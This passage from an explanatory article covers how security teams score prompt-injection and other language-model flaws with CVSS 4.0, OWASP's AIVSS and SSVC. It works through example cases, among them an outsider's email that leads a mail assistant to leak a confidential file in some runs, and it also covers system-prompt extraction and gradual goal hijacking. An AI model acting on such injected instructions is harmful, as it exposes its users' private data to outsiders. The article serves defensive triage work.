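A later flaw in ChatGPT shows how much that step matters. According to The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026), a malicious shared link could run code in a signed-in user's session and read private conversations. It was rated P1, a label for the most urgent bugs, and OpenAI fixed it. In both cases a chat page ran a script it should not have, but the script reached other people at OpenAI and its own author at Eurostar.

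Eurostar's handling of the report influenced the coverage but has no bearing on any of these classes. City AM reports that two emails went unanswered, that the company lost track of the disclosure while changing its reporting process, and that it accused the testers of blackmail for persisting. Eurostar treated the testers badly when, as far as the newspaper could tell, they had followed the rules. That doesn't make a system prompt confidential, and Eurostar's use of the label "experimental service" doesn't remove a scripting bug.

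### Where the success rate enters a CVSS score

The scores out of ten for OpsTree REMS, MoviePilot and EchoLeak come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, an association of incident response teams, maintains the system and published the current edition, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, in 2023. An analyst picks a value for each of eleven base metrics, five on how an attack works and six on its impact, and a calculator turns these values into a score. None of the metrics is a percentage, so an analyst who knows that an attack works in 6 per cent of runs has to decide which metric that success rate affects.

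Security teams have faced this problem before with race conditions. In a race condition, two operations run at nearly the same time, and the attack works only if they finish in the wrong order. The attacker can't control the timing, so they keep trying. The Eclipse Foundation explains that under the older CVSS 3.1, needing multiple attempts counted towards high Attack Complexity.

Version 4.0 split that metric in two. Attack Complexity now covers only what the attacker must do to defeat a protection, such as bypassing a defence built into the system or obtaining a secret specific to the target. FIRST states that it doesn't relate to the time or number of attempts an attack takes. The new metric, Attack Requirements, covers those instead. Its value is "Present" when success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't fully control and the attack "may need to be launched multiple times". Checkmarx,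 a software security company, gives CVE-2024-6387 as a real example of a vulnerability whose Attack Requirements are Present. It is a race condition in the remote-login program OpenSSH that might let a stranger take over a server.

A payload that works in 3 runs out of 50 fits this description well. The text and the assistant are the same in every run, and chance in the sampling decides the result, so the natural choice is low complexity with requirements present. If the payload also had to evade an injection filter, complexity would be high as well. Analysts don't need to settle whether a model's training to resist injection counts as a protection or is simply how the model behaves, because the calculator gives the same score whether complexity is high, requirements are present, or both.

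User Interaction is harder to score, partly because the phrase "zero-click" suggests the value None. The metric has three values. None means that nobody except the attacker has to do anything. Passive covers ordinary use that exposes someone to the payload, such as viewing a web page that an attacker has altered. Active covers deliberate steps, such as accepting a warning or importing a file in a particular way. An employee who asks for a summary of the morning's mail is using the product normally, so the value is Passive. It would be None if the assistant summarised each email on arrival without anyone asking.

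Here is the second invented case in full.

| Metric | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network | The outsider sends the email from anywhere |
| Attack Complexity | Low | The payload defeats no specific protection |
| Attack Requirements | Present | The attack succeeds only in some runs |
| Privileges Required | None | The outsider has no account |
| User Interaction | Passive | The employee asks for an ordinary summary |
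| Confidentiality, vulnerable system | High | The outsider obtains a confidential file |
| Integrity and availability, vulnerable system | None | Nothing changes or stops working |
| All three impacts, subsequent systems | None | The assistant and the file store are one product |

In the standard notation this is CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:P/PR:N/UI:P/VC:H/VI:N/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N, which scores 6.0 (Medium). FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the string with it, so readers can see how the analyst reached it.

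Changing two of the choices shows how much each is worth.

| | Attack Requirements: Present | Attack Requirements: None |
|---|---|---|
| User Interaction: Passive | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| User Interaction: None | 8.2 | 8.7 |

Unreliability lowers an attack's score by at most 1.1 points. The reduction is the same whether the attack works in 6 or 40 per cent of runs, because the metric has only two values. FIRST reserves "None" for attacks that work "under all or most instances" but sets no figure. An attack that works nineteen times in twenty clearly qualifies, but it is unclear whether one that works half the time does. The ticket should therefore include the measured rate and its interval beside the score, because readers cannot recover the rate from the score.

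Whether the employee has to ask for the summary changes the severity score by up to 2.2 points, more than the attack's reliability does. That difference seems too large for an assistant that people consult twenty times a day.

If an attack needs a particular configuration, the analyst scores the product as if it were configured that way, so a setting that decides the class has no effect on the base score. An account that anyone can create generally doesn't count as a required privilege. The analyst should score only the impact they are confident an attacker can achieve, so they shouldn't score a one-file leak as the loss of the whole file store.

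The third invented case, in which any employee can read a forbidden document, scores 7.1. The only differences are that the attacker needs an ordinary account, the attack always works, and no victim takes part. The score for the first case depends on the answer to question 3 of the procedure, which the calculator can't determine. If the system prompt isn't confidential, every impact is None and the score is 0.0. If the analyst counts its disclosure as a minor loss of confidentiality, as in the OpsTree record, the score is 5.3.

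Content issues mostly fall outside CVSS. In *Beyond CVSS*, written for the bounty platform Intigriti, Barlow (2026) would use CVSS when an injection makes a shop's chatbot look up another customer's order, but not when a model writes something hateful. No data has leaked in the second case, and the harm depends on the audience. The same hateful sentence does far more damage in the marketing for a children's book than on an internal page. Barlow recommends that each company write its own severity table, based on the outcomes it fears most. Intigriti has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells help with such tables, but the reasoning is sound. A company that wrote its table before its first incident would at least rate later ones consistently.

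### What AIVSS and SSVC add

Some practitioners think CVSS underrates flaws in agents. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has drafted an extension called AIVSS, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, now at version 0.8. It starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds part of the distance between that score and ten, depending on how much the agent can do:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M

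F is the sum of ten factors, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. The factors are the agent's autonomy, its tools, control by natural language, use of context, non-determinism, opacity, memory, changing identity, work with other agents, and ability to modify itself. T depends on whether attackers already use the flaw, and is 0.97 when a working demonstration exists. M ranges from 1 for weak defences to 0.67 for strong ones.

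For the assistant in the second case, a reasonable set of values is 1 each for language and non-determinism, 0.5 each for autonomy, tools, context, opacity and memory, and 0 for the rest. F is then 4.5, and with weak defences:

(6.0 + 4.0 × 0.45 × 0.97) × 1 = 7.7

The score rises from Medium to High, but unreliability now counts twice, lowering the CVSS score through Attack Requirements and raising the AIVSS score through the factor for non-determinism. If the same attack worked every time, on an assistant that always behaved the same way, the CVSS score would be 1.1 points higher, at 7.1, but the AIVSS score would be only 0.4 points higher, at 8.1.

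The AIVSS formula also adds points when the CVSS score is zero. Extracting a harmless system prompt from this assistant scores 0.0 under CVSS but would score 4.4, or Medium, under AIVSS. A triager should assign the class first and score only the reports that qualify as security issues.

OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor, but the total is multiplied by M, which is 0.67 for strong defences. That would bring the second case down to 5.2, below its CVSS score, and no flaw in a strongly defended agent can score above 6.7. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and open to review.

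OWASP works through ten examples with CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4. After amplification, the scores range from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven examples rated Critical and three High. OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equal, so the method can't rank the seven Critical examples against each other. All ten may really be that serious, since OWASP chose them to illustrate core risks, but a team with forty open tickets would still want scores that separate findings more.

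The largest score increase among the examples is also the least reliable. An attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goal over a long conversation, and the score rises from 2.1 under CVSS to 7.1 under AIVSS. OWASP concludes that the agent's design is the main source of risk in such cases. But it set User Interaction to Active because "the attacker must engage in a dialogue", and FIRST defines that metric as participation by someone other than the attacker. With the value corrected to None, the CVSS score is 6.3 and the AIVSS score is 8.6, so the agent's design adds 2.3 points instead of 5.0. A busy triager could misread the metric in the same way.

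The list of factors is more useful than the total because it gives a triager ten places to look for a fix. When the rise is large, OWASP advises reducing the agent's autonomy, tools or memory before addressing the underlying flaw. In the second case, that could mean preventing the assistant from loading outside images while it has confidential files in context.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a total score. The analyst answers a few multiple-choice questions, such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how useful it is to an attacker, whether it gives partial or total control, and whether it threatens public safety. The answers lead to an action, ranging from deferring the repair to making it immediately. Different parties use different trees because, for example, a vendor writing a patch weighs different factors from a hospital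 deciding when to install it.

SSVC suits injection findings in one respect, which is that it takes account of whether attackers are already using the flaw. If the server logs show that a stranger has begun using the attack in the second case, its CVSS base score stays at 6.0, but the answer to SSVC's first question changes from "proof of concept" to "active", and the recommended action may change too. SSVC has no direct input for a success rate either, though the rate can affect the assessment of how useful the flaw is to an attacker. OWASP is preparing an SSVC tree for agents and intends people to use it alongside AIVSS.

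### Whether the scores tell findings apart

A severity scale is useful only if it gives different scores to findings that differ and two people using it give the same finding similar scores. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) tested the first condition in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*. They collected 56 published attacks on language models, eight from each of seven groups, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and model theft. They scored each attack with CVSS, SSVC and two older methods, DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating.

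Very different kinds of attacks received nearly the same scores, though scoring systems with broader, less technical factors separated them somewhat better. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that the conventional systems suit such attacks poorly and that the field needs new ones.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Three language models of the time, including GPT-4o, did the scoring, and the researchers averaged their scores and checked their reasoning. Averaging pulls scores towards the middle. More importantly, the models scored attack techniques from research papers, and a technique has no fixed impact. An injection that is trivial in a chatbot without tools is severe in an assistant that can read a company's files. Scores for techniques in the abstract should look alike, because they leave out most of what separates one real finding from another.

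The check on the method is also weaker than it looks. Mansour Bahar and Wazan had the models score nine ordinary vulnerabilities that already had official values. The CVSS values matched completely for seven of the nine, but the SSVC values did so for only one, and 9 of the 36 individual SSVC answers differed. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to the passage of time, since attackers lose interest in old flaws. That can explain a change from "active" to "proof of concept", but not why the models rated three of the flaws as giving an attacker partial control when the official answer was total. The nine flaws were also public and years old, so their official CVSS scores may have been in the models' training data.

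The study is now mainly of historical interest because it used 2024 models. It also didn't test whether human analysts agree with one another, and there are plenty of signs that they don't. Microsoft's and the US National Vulnerability Database's severity scores for EchoLeak were 1.8 points apart. The Eclipse Foundation often receives three scores for one flaw, from the reporter, the project's developers and its own security team, and the three discuss the differences until they agree.

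The discussion works best when each person chooses values before hearing the others' and the group then compares those values rather than the total scores. Two analysts who both arrive at 7.1 for the second case may have made different mistakes. If one chose Passive for user interaction and the other chose None, they disagree about how employees use the assistant, and they can check its usage logs to see who is right.
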